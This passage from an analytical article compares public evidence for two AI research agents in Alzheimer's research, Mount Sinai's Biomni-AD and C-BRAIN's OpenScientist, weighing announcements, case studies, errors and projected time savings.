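In Mount Sinai's March 2026 announcement, the investigators said that early testing of Biomni-AD had identified "robust biological signals" and helped to rank drug targets with "greater speed and confidence than conventional approaches". The announcement doesn't name any gene, dataset or conventional approach.

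Without those details, the claim could mean many things. If the agent's top target were TREM2, a microglial gene that researchers have linked to Alzheimer's for more than a decade, that would be reassuring but not very useful. A gene that nobody had considered would be much more interesting if the same signal appeared in a second group of patients. "Confidence" might refer to stronger statistical evidence, or only to how sure the scientists felt.

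The data behind the claim don't seem to be public. The Biomni preprint, the only paper on the AD Data Initiative's page for the team, contains no Alzheimer's study. When the host of the June podcast asked Kexin Huang what he hoped somebody would find the answer to, he said a treatment might one day come out of a Biomni-AD session, and didn't mention any discoveries so far. The AD Data Initiative's guide to the Alzheimer's Association's July conference included a poster about AD Workbench and a link to the podcast, but no session or result from Biomni-AD.

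The team may have unpublished findings. Nine months is not long to confirm a result in the laboratory and write it up, and Hebenstreit and colleagues cite an average of 199 days from preprint to journal publication. But posting a preprint or a list of the targets the agent ranked takes only days.

Early in 2026, before the award, the team held a contest called the Biomni-AD Discovery Prize. Mount Sinai describes it in one sentence, as an event where researchers used the agent to tackle real Alzheimer's questions. The number of entries, the winners and the findings don't appear to be public. This is a pity, because the contest could have provided the missing evidence. Even a short list of the questions, noting which ones the agent handled badly, would help researchers decide whether to use it.

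Mount Sinai also announced plans for an ADA Consortium, which would extend the collaboration beyond the two universities and build on the community around Biomni's open-source code. There is no sign yet that it has produced research results.

The most promising plan is to run what Mount Sinai calls "call-for-hypothesis" initiatives. Researchers would use Biomni-AD to generate hypotheses from data and rank them, and scientists at Mount Sinai would test the best ones in the laboratory. One hypothesis might be that switching off a certain gene helps microglia to clear amyloid, which the laboratory could test on cells in a dish. If the team published every result, including the failures, outsiders could see how often the agent's ideas are right. The test would be even better if the team mixed in some hypotheses that experts had chosen without the agent, and didn't tell the laboratory which were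 which. Mount Sinai gave no dates for these initiatives in March, and no results seem to have appeared since.

### How C-BRAIN's tools compare

C-BRAIN, the consortium that released three open-source tools at the July conference, has published much more about what its software can do. Its tools include OpenScientist, an agent that does a similar job to Biomni-AD. Roberts, Abrams and colleagues posted the preprint *OpenScientist* (2026) in March, two days before the AD Data Initiative announced its prize winners. *Nature Medicine* published the study on 16 November, according to Frontier's *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery* (2026).

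Two of the main case studies in the preprint are about Alzheimer's. In the first, OpenScientist received blood test and brain scan data on 325 people, along with the study's original grant proposal, and had to carry out the planned analysis. It found that the blood test that best predicted amyloid in the brain was based on p-tau217, a form of the protein tau. The study's own scientists had separately reached the same conclusion. This is good evidence that the agent can do a real Alzheimer's analysis correctly, but it isn't a discovery, because p-tau217 was already a leading blood test for the disease.

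The agent also needed ten runs to reach that result. In early runs, it read blank cells as zeros, so it counted people with no scan result as having no amyloid. It also treated duplicate records as separate people and used a cut-off from the literature instead of the study's own. The scientists corrected these errors by rewriting their instructions and cleaning the data. They knew the study well, but a newcomer might have accepted the first answer.

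The second case study used data on individual neurons from eight brain donors. Some of the neurons contained tangles of tau, a hallmark of Alzheimer's. The scientists asked how the tangles affect the acidity of lysosomes, the compartments where a cell breaks down its waste. OpenScientist found that genes for the pump that makes lysosomes acidic were more active in neurons with tangles, while genes for several channels in the lysosome's membrane were less active. It proposed that the problem lies in those channels, not in the pump.

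This is a new and specific hypothesis, which is more than Biomni-AD has made public. An expert who recalculated the changes in gene activity got nearly the same numbers. But some of the evidence is weak. One of the channel genes, TMEM175, was only about 1% less active in neurons with tangles, a difference that was statistically significant but may not matter to the cell. The analysis also didn't fully account for many of the neurons coming from the same donor. The next step would be to measure the acidity of lysosomes in living neurons with and without tangles.

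In a study of a blood cancer, the developers tested whether the agent would report findings that the data didn't support. They shuffled the labels for each patient's disease stage without telling the agent. It found no support in the shuffled data for three hypotheses it had supported using the real data, and it noted that something seemed wrong with the dataset.

Roberts and colleagues say that OpenScientist completes in minutes what would take people weeks to months, typically for under $10 a run. The times for people are again experts' estimates, and for the study of tangles the paper's figure is only "several days". OpenScientist's times don't appear to include the scientists' work between the ten runs of the blood-test study, or the time they spent checking every script.

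Costa (2026) reports in *How AI Is Changing the Pace of Discovery*, a post for the chip maker NVIDIA, that C-BRAIN reaches more than 200 research groups and that OpenScientist could save over a million hours a year. That is about 5,000 hours per group, or the work of two and a half full-time scientists. If each successful analysis saves a month of work, a group would have to complete about 31 of them a year to save that much time. The million-hour figure is a projection, not a count of hours already saved. NVIDIA also works with C-BRAIN and sells the chips that its tools run on.

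The published case studies come from people who helped build or test OpenScientist and who chose which cases to feature. Detailed reports from independent users would be more convincing, but there don't seem to be any yet for C-BRAIN's tools.
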